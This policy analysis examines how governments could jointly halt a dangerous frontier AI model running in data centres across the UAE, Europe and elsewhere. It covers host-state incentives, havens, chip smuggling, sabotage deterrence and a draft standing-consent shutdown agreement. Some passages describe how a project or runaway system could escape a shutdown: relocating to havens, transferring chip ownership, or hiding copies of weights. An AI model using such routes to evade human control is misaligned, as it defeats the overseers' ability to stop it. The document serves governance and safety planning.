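| Who may use it? | American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies | How quickly either government could remove an approved user |
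| Who secures it? | The UAE prevents diversion of the technology, the site meets US security standards, and both governments tighten checks on customers | Who guards the buildings |
| Who may shut it down in an emergency? | Nothing | Everything |

These terms are meant to keep American technology away from unapproved users. They don't cover an approved user whose own model has become dangerous.

One of the safeguards could still help with a shutdown. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a G42 pilot that gives American partners a live view of the US-made chips in the UAE and tracks the work running on them. American officials could use it to check whether the computing in Abu Dhabi had stopped. But Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the arrangement voluntary, so G42 might be free to end it when the Americans needed it.

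### What the United States could withhold

The United States can severely penalize a host state that refuses to take part in a shutdown, starting by restricting its access to chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* lets G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they meet security and reporting requirements. If each chip matches two and a half H100s, that is about 88,000 H100-equivalents per company, or 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

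A rule of July 10, 2026, lets approved organizations in the UAE receive advanced chips without individual licenses, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes the Emirati government and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are also on the list, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply again.

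Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. In July, G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, American officials could give orders to the owner of the chips in Abu Dhabi as well as to the developer, but they would still need Emirati cooperation to enter the data center.

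G42 also has a lot of property under US jurisdiction. It has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). The 2025 agreement commits the UAE to match its data center investment at home with investment in the United States, as Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reports. Each new data center in Abu Dhabi should therefore add to the Emirati assets that the US Treasury could freeze.

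Soliman argues that Gulf states can defend their data centers. He cites figures, running to May 6, that Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones during the war and that about 5% got through. That is still 403 hits, and a single one could disable a building. Gulf governments will want American help to lower that number. In July the UAE and US Central Command set up a joint AI task force in Abu Dhabi, whose work includes protecting critical infrastructure, according to the UAE Embassy.

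In its November rule on Chinese access to American chips, the US government warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower export status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A president could threaten similar measures against a host state that refuses to join a shutdown.

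If Washington withheld future chips from the UAE, the ones already there could keep running, and withdrawing air defense would endanger American companies' sites. The UAE has invested over $1 trillion in the United States, which gives many Americans a reason to oppose a quarrel. Emirati officials may therefore doubt that Washington would carry out its worst threats, and might use the first days of an emergency to negotiate.

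### The UAE's claim that it is not hedging

The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, addressed doubts about his country's loyalty at a think tank conference in early May. "The UAE is all in on American tech," he said. "We are not hedging." The US government seems largely to accept this assurance, judging by its July rule.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, are more doubtful. They wrote a month after the ambassador, though not in reply, that Gulf states had "uncomfortably close ties" to the Chinese government and an interest in using AI for surveillance. They warned the United States against relying too much on a region at risk of war. They also mention a data center venture worth more than $30 billion that the UAE is pursuing with France. This suggests that Abu Dhabi is spreading its investments, though among American allies.

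The ambassador's claim concerns suppliers, but a government that buys only American chips could still refuse to switch them off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts of AI compute to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a host with even a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. In a shutdown, a host could instead threaten to keep its machines running unless it received more chips or security guarantees.

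### Europe after the June order

European governments have invested little in frontier developers and host few of their chips, but they depend on American services. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that suppliers outside the EU provide over four fifths of its technology and 70% of its cloud services. When the June order took Fable 5 offline, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called it a "wake-up call". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

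On June 3, nine days before the order, the European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. The full package targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not yet confirmed who will pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who heads the EuroStack Industry Initiative, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

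Funding is an obvious weakness in Europe's AI plans. In October, Stanciuc reported that a €30 billion European AI program had only about €1 billion committed. Europe's official target of tripling data center capacity in five to seven years is also modest, since it requires growth of only 17% to 25% a year. OpenAI alone expects to go from about 2 gigawatts to more than 10 in two years.

The June order showed that a government with authority over a developer can stop a model worldwide in an evening, which gave European governments a reason to want their own means of shutting models down. It also gave them a reason to distrust Washington's use of that power. The US government consulted none of them, published no evaluation of the danger, and restored access for American institutions first. If it later asked them to act on a more serious threat, European officials would reasonably ask whether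 the danger was real or the request served American policy. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab warned that unilateral control could encourage allies to reduce their dependence on American AI.

So far, though, Europeans have mostly asked for technology that nobody else can switch off, and few have asked for the power to switch off a dangerous system themselves. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticized his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The sovereignty package also focuses on supply. If it succeeds, more of Europe's computing will belong to companies that American officials can't easily pressure, so a coordinated shutdown will need more European consent.

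European governments have their own interest in enforcing safety rules. A system that escaped control in Texas would endanger people in Paris too, and the EU's AI law would lose credibility if Washington made all the important decisions. Britain also seems to want a role, since it proposed in October to inspect foreign AI companies. These governments would probably be more willing to join a shutdown if they had examined the evidence themselves.

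Norway would lose little by closing its one known candidate site. It would lose far more if the share prices of large American technology companies fell, because its state pension fund, twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, owns shares in most of them. But as with MGX's shares in OpenAI, refusing to close the site would not protect the fund's shares.

### The choices compared

The table assumes that the United States is asking and that the target is an American developer.

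| Host | If it joins | If it delays | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Keeps American chips and defense, but loses a tenant and interrupts its own services | Can bargain over chips and compensation, but may miss the time when a shutdown works | May end up with a powerful system on its own soil, but risks its chip supply, its American assets and its air defense |
| Saudi Arabia | Earns goodwill at little cost, since it has few large sites | Can see what the UAE does first | May attract displaced customers, but risks the chip approvals that Humain needs |
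| Qatar | Earns goodwill and has little to switch off | Has little effect on the outcome | Gains little and strains its alliance with the United States |
| EU members | Protect their people, but look obedient to Washington | Can examine the evidence, but may disagree among themselves | Assert their independence, but risk losing American cloud services and models |
| UK | Keeps close intelligence ties at little cost | Can find a legal basis | Gains little |
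| Norway | Closes one modest building | Can find out who uses the building | Gains little |

### If the United States asks

The UAE would probably join the shutdown, because if it refused it could lose the chips its whole AI plan depends on. Its rulers could act within hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and the same officials could tell those utilities to cut power to the data centers. The UAE is less likely to refuse than to delay the shutdown for a few days while it negotiates over compensation or future chips.

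Britain and Norway would probably join the shutdown once they saw convincing evidence, and EU members would take longer. A slow European government would do less damage than a slow UAE government once the Abu Dhabi campus opens, because Europe has so few of the chips. A slow European government could still ruin the plan if even one running copy of the model was dangerous.

### If the United States protects the developer

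If American officials instead wanted the system for themselves or did not believe the evidence, q would fall almost to zero, because the shutdown could not succeed without the United States. A host that closed its own sites would gain almost no safety and would risk American retaliation. The UAE would almost certainly keep the machines running.

Personal and financial ties could make American protection more likely. MGX used a digital currency issued by a firm affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article republished by ChinaTechNews.com. The July rule provided for favorable review of MGX's chip applications, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about it. Some of the people deciding whether to close a project backed by MGX might therefore have reasons to spare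 it, though none of this proves that the investment influenced the rule.

European governments could still close the project's data centers in their countries to secure a local copy of the weights or to express their alarm publicly. They could also restrict sales of the model, which would reduce the developer's income without stopping its research in the United States.

### If Europe asks first

A European request would succeed mainly by persuading Washington. Europe would lose so little by closing a building in Norway that American officials might not take it as proof of serious concern. They would probably take the request more seriously if European governments gave up services that their own hospitals and companies use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has suggested pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. A joint request from those countries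 would be harder to dismiss as European jealousy of American companies.

The UAE would most likely wait to see what the United States did. Europe's strongest leverage over the AI industry is probably ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make advanced chips. But withholding those machines, or the chips themselves, would not stop a system that is already running.

### Evidence that would change this assessment

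Useful evidence about the UAE may come by April 6, 2027. If G42 becomes an American company, a US order will reach further into Abu Dhabi. If G42 lets its approval lapse and starts buying Chinese chips, Al Otaiba's claim will look much weaker. The UAE would be more likely to respond quickly if a published lease named who could halt the campus. A dispute over the trigger would be more likely if the state held a large stake in OpenAI and a seat on its board. A practice request would be better evidence than any of these. American officials could ask G42, without notice, to suspend one harmless job and time the response.

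If US officials share their evidence with allies before they next restrict a model, European governments will have less reason to distrust the request that follows. If they issue another order like the one in June without consulting anyone, those governments may be slow to act on even a genuine warning. The final text of the Cloud and AI Development Act will show whether the EU wants any power to shut down the new data centers it is trying to build.

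## States that refuse, and places to relocate

A shutdown can fail if one country keeps its own sites running, or if another takes in the project after it has lost its sites elsewhere. Some governments would refuse on principle, because they think the alarm is false or see it as a cover for American industrial policy. Better evidence might change their minds, but money probably wouldn't. Others, possibly including the UAE, would accept a shutdown but delay it until they were paid. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two groups apart, because a government holding out for money can also say it needs more evidence.

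Other governments would be willing to act but unable to. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If the other 50,000 were running somewhere else, even a willing Malaysian official could not have switched them off. Inspectors and information would help such a government more than pressure would.

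### The advantage of joining last

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described public goods whose total supply equals the smallest contribution, which gives every member of the group a veto. A shutdown follows this weakest-link rule if a dangerous system can continue at any one site, because the project then needs only one willing host.

A state's bargaining power grows as the others join. Suppose a shutdown needs five states and each will join with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The first state's consent helps only if the other four also join, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. After four have joined, the fifth alone decides whether the plan works. If success is worth $100 billion to the coalition, it should pay up to $41 billion for the first state's consent and up to $100 billion for the last, so each state has a reason to wait.

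Laboratory experiments show that cooperation can fail even when nobody gains by holding out. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, discuss a game in which each player chooses a number c from 1 to 7. If m is the lowest number anyone in the group chose, a player earns

60 + 20m − 10c

Each player earns 130 if all choose 7 and 70 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 earns just 10 if anyone else chooses 1. When groups played repeatedly, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest quickly approached 1. Caution explains much of this. In a group of eight where everyone picks either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected earnings only if there is more than a 50% chance that the other seven all choose 7, which requires each of them to be about 91% likely to do so.

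Groups did much better when they could exclude uncooperative players. A coalition can't exclude a country whose chips are running, but it can try to make that country's cooperation unnecessary, for example by closing enough other sites that the remaining ones can't sustain the work. Caparrós and Finus also argue that when countries have different costs and benefits, some will have to pay others to cooperate. That would work on a state that is holding out for payment, though each payment gives the next state a reason to ask for one.

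### How Russia shelters ransomware groups

Russian-speaking groups took at least 69% of the cryptocurrency paid in ransomware attacks in 2023, more than $500 million, according to TRM Labs' *New TRM Report Reveals Russian-speaking Groups Dominate Ransomware*. Not all of these groups work from Russia, but the ones there have rarely had to fear arrest.

That protection has become selective. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized infrastructure belonging to Cryptex and two other money-laundering services. About a week later, Russian investigators said they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with Cryptex and one of the others and seized $16 million in rubles. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by Recorded Future, found no comparable Russian action against four members of the TrickBot group whom Germany had placed on the EU's most-wanted list. Recorded Future thinks politicians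 and the security services probably protect them. Some of the evidence comes from leaked chats, in which criminals may exaggerate their connections.

Under foreign pressure, Russia gave up the launderers, who were of little use to the state, but not the hackers who may have been useful to its intelligence services. A frontier model would be worth far more to a government than any ransomware gang, so a country sheltering such a model would probably give it up last.

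### Companies that change their names and addresses

Some hosting companies sell protection from the law. The Record explains that they call themselves "bulletproof" because they don't respond to victims' complaints or legal filings. The ransomware group LockBit was a customer of one of them, the Russian company Media Land, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*.

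The EU's sanctions on another host, Stark Industries, show how such a company can use advance warning. On May 8, 2025, a news outlet reported that the brothers who owned Stark would be on the next sanctions list. By May 16, one of Stark's networks belonged to a new Moldovan company, according to webhosting.today (2026). The sanctions took effect on May 20, and nine days later the business had a new name and a Dutch legal owner. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reported that the security company Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". Dutch authorities took a year to arrest the co-owners of the two companies that had taken over Stark's infrastructure, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

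Stark used its 12 days of warning to escape, which supports Premise 4. Its successor still operated for a year in the Netherlands, an EU member, so a haven can also be inside the coalition.

But Stark mostly moved internet addresses and paperwork. Shipowners do something similar when they use a flag of convenience, registering a ship in a country with looser rules while sailing the same routes. An AI developer could also transfer ownership of its chips to a new company overnight, which might defeat an order that named the old one. The data center would not have moved, though, and the host country's police could still enter it. An order that names the site rather than the owner would avoid the problem.

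### Chips that take a detour

Goods can also reach a forbidden destination through a third country. Russia obtained many Western products after the 2022 sanctions through traders in countries that had not joined them. AI chips have reached China by similar routes. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed servers on to China.

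Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate combines two methods:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI adjusted this total for false allegations, chips that never arrived and cases that nobody detected, which gave a median of about 530,000.
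- **Resale.** Reporters have counted sellers in China and described the size of their deals. Multiplying the number of sellers by their likely sales, and allowing for chips that bypass them, gave about 700,000.

Both methods depend heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI puts the share of diversion that has been detected at between 10% and 80%.

Smuggling on this scale could equip a haven over several years, but not during an emergency. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025, or 1,300 a day. At 16 H100s per copy, a day's smuggled chips could run about 80 copies of a model. The chips already in China matter much more, and they total roughly two million H100-equivalents. China also might not need a fugitive developer to bring it a model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think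 China could very likely steal one if it wanted to.

### The size of site that matters

The table is based on Barnett's range for training and on the assumptions that each chip is an H100, each copy of a model needs 16 chips, and a site draws as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2 does.

| Compute left running (H100-equivalents) | Power | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 kilowatts | Run one copy |
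| 10,000 | 8 megawatts | Train a model at the low end of Barnett's range, or run 625 copies |
| 100,000 | 83 megawatts | Train a model at the high end, or run 6,250 copies |
| 660,000 (the estimate for smuggled chips) | 550 megawatts | Run about 41,000 copies |

How long a haven can stay open matters as well as its size. A training run planned for two months on 100,000 chips would take 20 months on 10,000. A haven with 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a problem for training if it can stay open for a year or two. In an emergency of a few weeks, only sites with around 100,000 or more would matter for training. For inference, no size is safe if a single copy can do the harm. If the danger is automated research, the limit is probably in the thousands of copies, or tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, but nobody has measured it.

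Large data centers are too visible and take too long to build to be good hiding places, but an 83-megawatt one, enough for the high end of Barnett's range, might go unnoticed. Cost is a better safeguard, because at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, such a site would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $4 billion, which few organizations could spend in secret. A project in a hurry would be more likely to take over a finished data center from another tenant than to build one.

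A haven would also depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and spare parts. Even China would struggle to replace those suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. But Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that some may keep them in military data centers where they won't admit inspectors.

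### Pressure on a state that refuses

Other governments could stop selling chips to a country that refuses to take part in the shutdown. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But chips already in the country would keep running.

Financial and trade sanctions have the same weakness, and their targets learn to avoid them. Cryptocurrency received by sanctioned entities, including Russian and Iranian ones, rose 694% in a year, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026). Sanctions are therefore more useful as a threat made in advance than as a way to stop a site within days.

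Barnett thinks economic pressure or the threat of force could manage a few uncooperative states, unless they have a lot of untracked hardware. Of these measures, only sabotage and force could stop a running site within hours against its host's wishes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for sabotage. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, so those rivals would sabotage any project that came close. If every state expected this, none would dare to race. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

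Hendrycks and Khoja defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), arguing that AI projects are easy targets because their security is lax and their data centers are too big and hot to hide underground. They want states to agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild sabotage, and to declare fully automated AI research off limits to everyone. MAIM mainly concerns rival great powers, but a coalition could use the same methods against a holdout.

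A state would first have to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI improves gradually, so no single step is as unmistakable as a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government might take chips bought for ordinary cloud services as a sign of a dangerous project, or miss a real one. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they had been watching China's AI industry for years. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, since no rival has tested exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

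The two sides also disagree about how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it could happen within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years, according to most projections. If they are right, both sabotage and diplomacy have time to work, and governments have less need for a shutdown in which everyone acts within hours. If Abecassis is right, a saboteur would need access to the site before the emergency began.

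Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a state that gives in loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but say that having to protect a project against sabotage would still slow it down.

An attacker must also consider retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. The gain from success must exceed

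(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.9, the gain must exceed about 12. But destroying a data center doesn't disarm its owner, who can retaliate even if the attack succeeds. The threshold then becomes (I + D) / π, or about 112. Against a small state that could do only 5 units of damage, it would be less than 7. Threats of force are therefore much more believable against a weak holdout than against China or the United States. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

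Better security would make sabotage more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM needs projects secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. If projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, rivals would have only missiles left to sabotage them with, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

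Sabotage also works best on targets easiest to find. The Iranian strikes on Amazon showed that a few drones can disable large data centers for months, but a project that moves to a haven might need only a rented hall and a copy of the weights, which would be harder to find. An attack on one hall would leave any other copies intact and might lead the host to hide them better.

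## Agreements negotiated before the emergency

A coordinated shutdown would have to happen much faster than governments usually negotiate. The main proposed remedy is to negotiate beforehand. Each host country would give standing consent, so that in an emergency its officials would only have to let an existing order take effect. Governments have already tried parts of this approach in agreements on nuclear accidents, suspicious ships and refrigerant gases.

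### The nuclear conventions of 1986

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later governments had two treaties, one on notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the assistance treaty at a special session on September 24–26 (IAEA, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The notification treaty opened for signature the same week, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway bound themselves to it on September 26 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986).

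Article 2 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state that has an accident to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, the states that the accident may physically affect. The convention covers any reactor wherever it is, as well as waste sites, transport and the radioactive material that powers some spacecraft. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask others for help, and they must promptly say whether they can help, but they are not obliged to do so. Neither convention lets one state shut down another's reactor.

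The notification duty has worked when the state had no wish to hide anything. In 2011, Japan told the IAEA about the Fukushima emergency on the day it began. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Later research pointed to a Russian nuclear complex, which Russia denied was the source. The duty may not have applied, because it covers only releases that could matter for another state's radiological safety, and the levels in Europe were too low to hurt anyone.

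A similar duty to report AI incidents would help countries like Malaysia, which might otherwise hear of an incident late or never. Sweden could discover Chernobyl from its own air samples, but a model improving itself inside a company releases nothing that a neighbor could measure. A notification treaty for AI would therefore depend even more on the honesty of the state that has the problem.

### Clocks for boarding ships

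A ship on the high seas is under the law of the country whose flag it flies, much as a data center is under the law of its host country. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, then signed agreements with flag states on how to get permission to board their ships. Liberia signed in February 2004 and Panama in May. Under both agreements, a boarding request that goes unanswered for two hours counts as approved, according to the Arms Control Association. Panama's agreement mattered because more ships flew its flag than any other country's, as President Bush noted in a statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2004).

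Later agreements differ in ways that would matter a lot for a shutdown. The table compares the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004), the Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) and the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008).

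| | Marshall Islands | Belize | Bahamas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Four hours | Two hours | Two hours, but only to confirm or deny the ship's nationality |
| Start of the clock | When the flag state acknowledges the request, which it must do immediately | When the flag state acknowledges the request, which it must do within two hours | When the other side makes the request |
| More time | No provision | The flag state may ask for it | Best efforts to answer the rest quickly |
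| Silence | Permission to check papers, question people and search | The other side must call to ask why. If it reaches nobody, it may check the ship's papers, and then search if they confirm the nationality | No permission |
| Open refusal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Even under the Marshall Islands text, American officers who get no reply within four hours may only search the ship. If they find weapons, they still need the flag state's permission to detain it. All three texts require each side to keep a contact point that can receive and answer requests at any hour. The Marshall Islands and Belize also agreed to review how the arrangement works at least once a year. The Bahamas obtained the best protection against mistakes, because its agreement requires a state that boards a ship on grounds that prove unfounded to provide "effective recourse" for the damage. That agreement had still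 not entered into force in early 2011.

It is hard to tell how well any of this works. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) reports that successive administrations supported the initiative, although early critics said that its effectiveness would be difficult to measure and that nobody could guarantee even participation. The agreements do show that states will accept deadlines measured in hours, and that some will let their silence count as consent.

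Ship-boarding agreements do not address how to carry out a shutdown once it is permitted. If a flag state does not reply, the American officers already alongside the ship can board it. A data center in Abu Dhabi has no American officers outside, so permission alone would not shut down its chips.

### The Kigali draft

The Kigali Amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigeration gases that warm the climate. Wilkinson and colleagues, at the British think tank Chatham House, use it as their example of a text prepared in advance. An American-led amendment had been fully drafted years before governments adopted one in Kigali in October 2016. Delegates also met informally alongside the official talks so that they could explore ideas without committing their governments.

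The draft shortened the last stage of the negotiation, but countries still took years to want an agreement, and the amendment entered into force only in January 2019. That delay was tolerable for gases that do their damage over decades. In an AI emergency, a drafted but unsigned text would save perhaps a few weeks of lawyers' work, which isn't enough if governments have only days. A shutdown requires the agreement to be in force already, with the domestic orders written.

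### What the AI proposals would allow

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements made of modules that governments could combine to suit a crisis. States would first fix the scope and main obligations and agree on red lines that activate particular protocols. At home, they would adopt emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions and let officials impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts. One module could cover halting a single project, but Wilkinson and colleagues don't draft one. They also suggest settling enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty only when governments bring the agreement into force. That makes drafting easier, but it postpones the questions that host countries would argue about in an emergency.

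The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Computing used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
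| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have passed the upper threshold in about ten minutes at full speed, so the treaty would end frontier training. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit.

This treaty does allow a single project to be halted, in two ways. Its technical body could order a pause in a training run that shows worrying capabilities. If a state or company were building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, any member could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Neither provision clearly covers the case at issue here, a finished model running on chips in several countries. The drafters acknowledge that their framework focuses on training and that controls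 on inference would be more invasive.

Its ordinary procedures are also slow for an emergency. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the United States and China then both agree to an inspection, the host has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A host could therefore keep them out for six days, plus however long the two governments took to decide. The drafters shortened the time for an explanation from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days to five, and say it may need to be shorter still. The inspection rules have no provision for treating a host's silence as permission.

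Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their "pause button" to stop all training above a threshold, but a regulator could also use it to stop only one company by refusing it chip licenses. These licenses work like the expiring ones described earlier, except that each runs out after a set number of calculations instead of a set time. An H100 licensed for 10²⁰ FLOP would stop after about 28 hours at full speed, or later if it were partly idle. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced opponent might tamper with it or forge licenses.

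All three proposals contain ideas useful for shutting down a single project, but none contains a procedure that several host governments could follow in an emergency.

### The least an agreement must contain

The ship-boarding agreements are a few pages each, and a usable shutdown agreement between a home state and one host state might need only seven clauses plus a list of the sites it covers.

1. **Trigger.** The text states which findings start the procedure and how many governments must accept them.
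2. **Lead authority.** One office in the home state sends the requests. Each host names an office that can decide at any hour, with a deputy.
3. **Standing consent.** The host signs an order in advance for a 72-hour halt at the listed sites. The order takes effect two hours after a request unless the host refuses in writing. A host that wants longer to think can have it, provided that the machines are off in the meantime.
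4. **Proof of shutdown.** The operator shares readings from the grid connection and the generators, and inspectors enter the site. Scher and Thiergart found that most methods of verifying AI agreements need years of research, but that physical inspections could begin immediately.
5. **Review and restart.** The developer gets a hearing during the 72 hours. The halt then ends unless the governments renew it, and every renewal has an end date.
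6. **Compensation.** If the alarm proves unfounded, the state that raised it pays. For a 72-hour halt of a one-gigawatt site, that would be the $50 million to $80 million estimated earlier.
7. **Drills.** At least once a year, the lead authority sends each host an unannounced practice request, like the one suggested earlier for G42.

The compensation clause makes the lead authority careful about raising an alarm and takes away a host's excuse for bargaining over money while the chips are running. The clause requiring drills may be the least expensive and the most likely to expose a bad plan, since a contact point that has never been tested at three in the morning may not answer a request at that hour.

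### A host that does not answer

Suppose the home state and the cooperative hosts have 80% of a project's compute and shut that share down as soon as the requests go out. The other 20% is in a country whose contact point does not respond. Under the sketch, the order takes effect there after two hours. If the operator then needs one more hour to power down, the chips in that country do as much work as the full fleet would in 0.6 hours (0.2 × 3). If the government had needed a day to decide, they would have done as much as the full fleet would in 5 hours (0.2 × 25).

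The developer's engineers could switch the machines off remotely, and the host country's consent would protect local staff from prosecution for letting them. If the developer has lost control, the data center's operator would have to do it, so the host would need to make obeying the order a condition of the operator's license. Inspectors who already work at the site could confirm the shutdown. A treaty alone would not make any of this lawful. Britain, for example, would need an act of Parliament to make the order binding on an operator.

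It is difficult to choose when the clock should start. In the Marshall Islands agreement it starts when the flag state acknowledges the request, so an official can keep it from starting by never acknowledging the request. The Bahamas agreement avoids this by counting from the request itself. But if a shutdown clock worked that way and silence meant consent, anyone who could forge a request and jam the host's telephone lines for two hours could close a data center. A reasonable compromise is to start the clock when a secure terminal in the host's office verifies the request and automatically acknowledges it. The two governments would test the link every week.

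A host government may also stay silent deliberately, to delay a shutdown. The two-hour deadline removes that option, because a government that wants its site to keep running has to refuse in writing, under its own name, before the time is up. It can still refuse, but the other governments will know the same morning rather than after days of talks about compensation.

### Objections to having the power at all

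A government could use the procedure against a company it dislikes. This risk is realistic, since an American court found that the administration had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights when it blacklisted the company. A government might also use the procedure to favor a rival developer, or call a project dangerous because dissidents use its model.

The draft treaty faces this objection on a larger scale, because it would have governments keep track of AI researchers as well as chips. Its drafters reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds superintelligence first, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. That reply will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence soon. A better answer for a single-project agreement is that it needs far less power, since it requires no list of researchers and the order covers named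 sites for three days. The treaty also contains a safeguard worth copying, a public statement in which the acting government explains the purpose of its action and the conditions for ending it.

A home government can already close the sites on its own soil, so the agreement mainly helps it close sites abroad, where each host country's right to refuse is a check on abuse. Standing consent weakens that check, because a host that isn't paying attention approves an abusive request by default. The short expiry limits the harm, but the weaker check is still a real drawback of the time limit.

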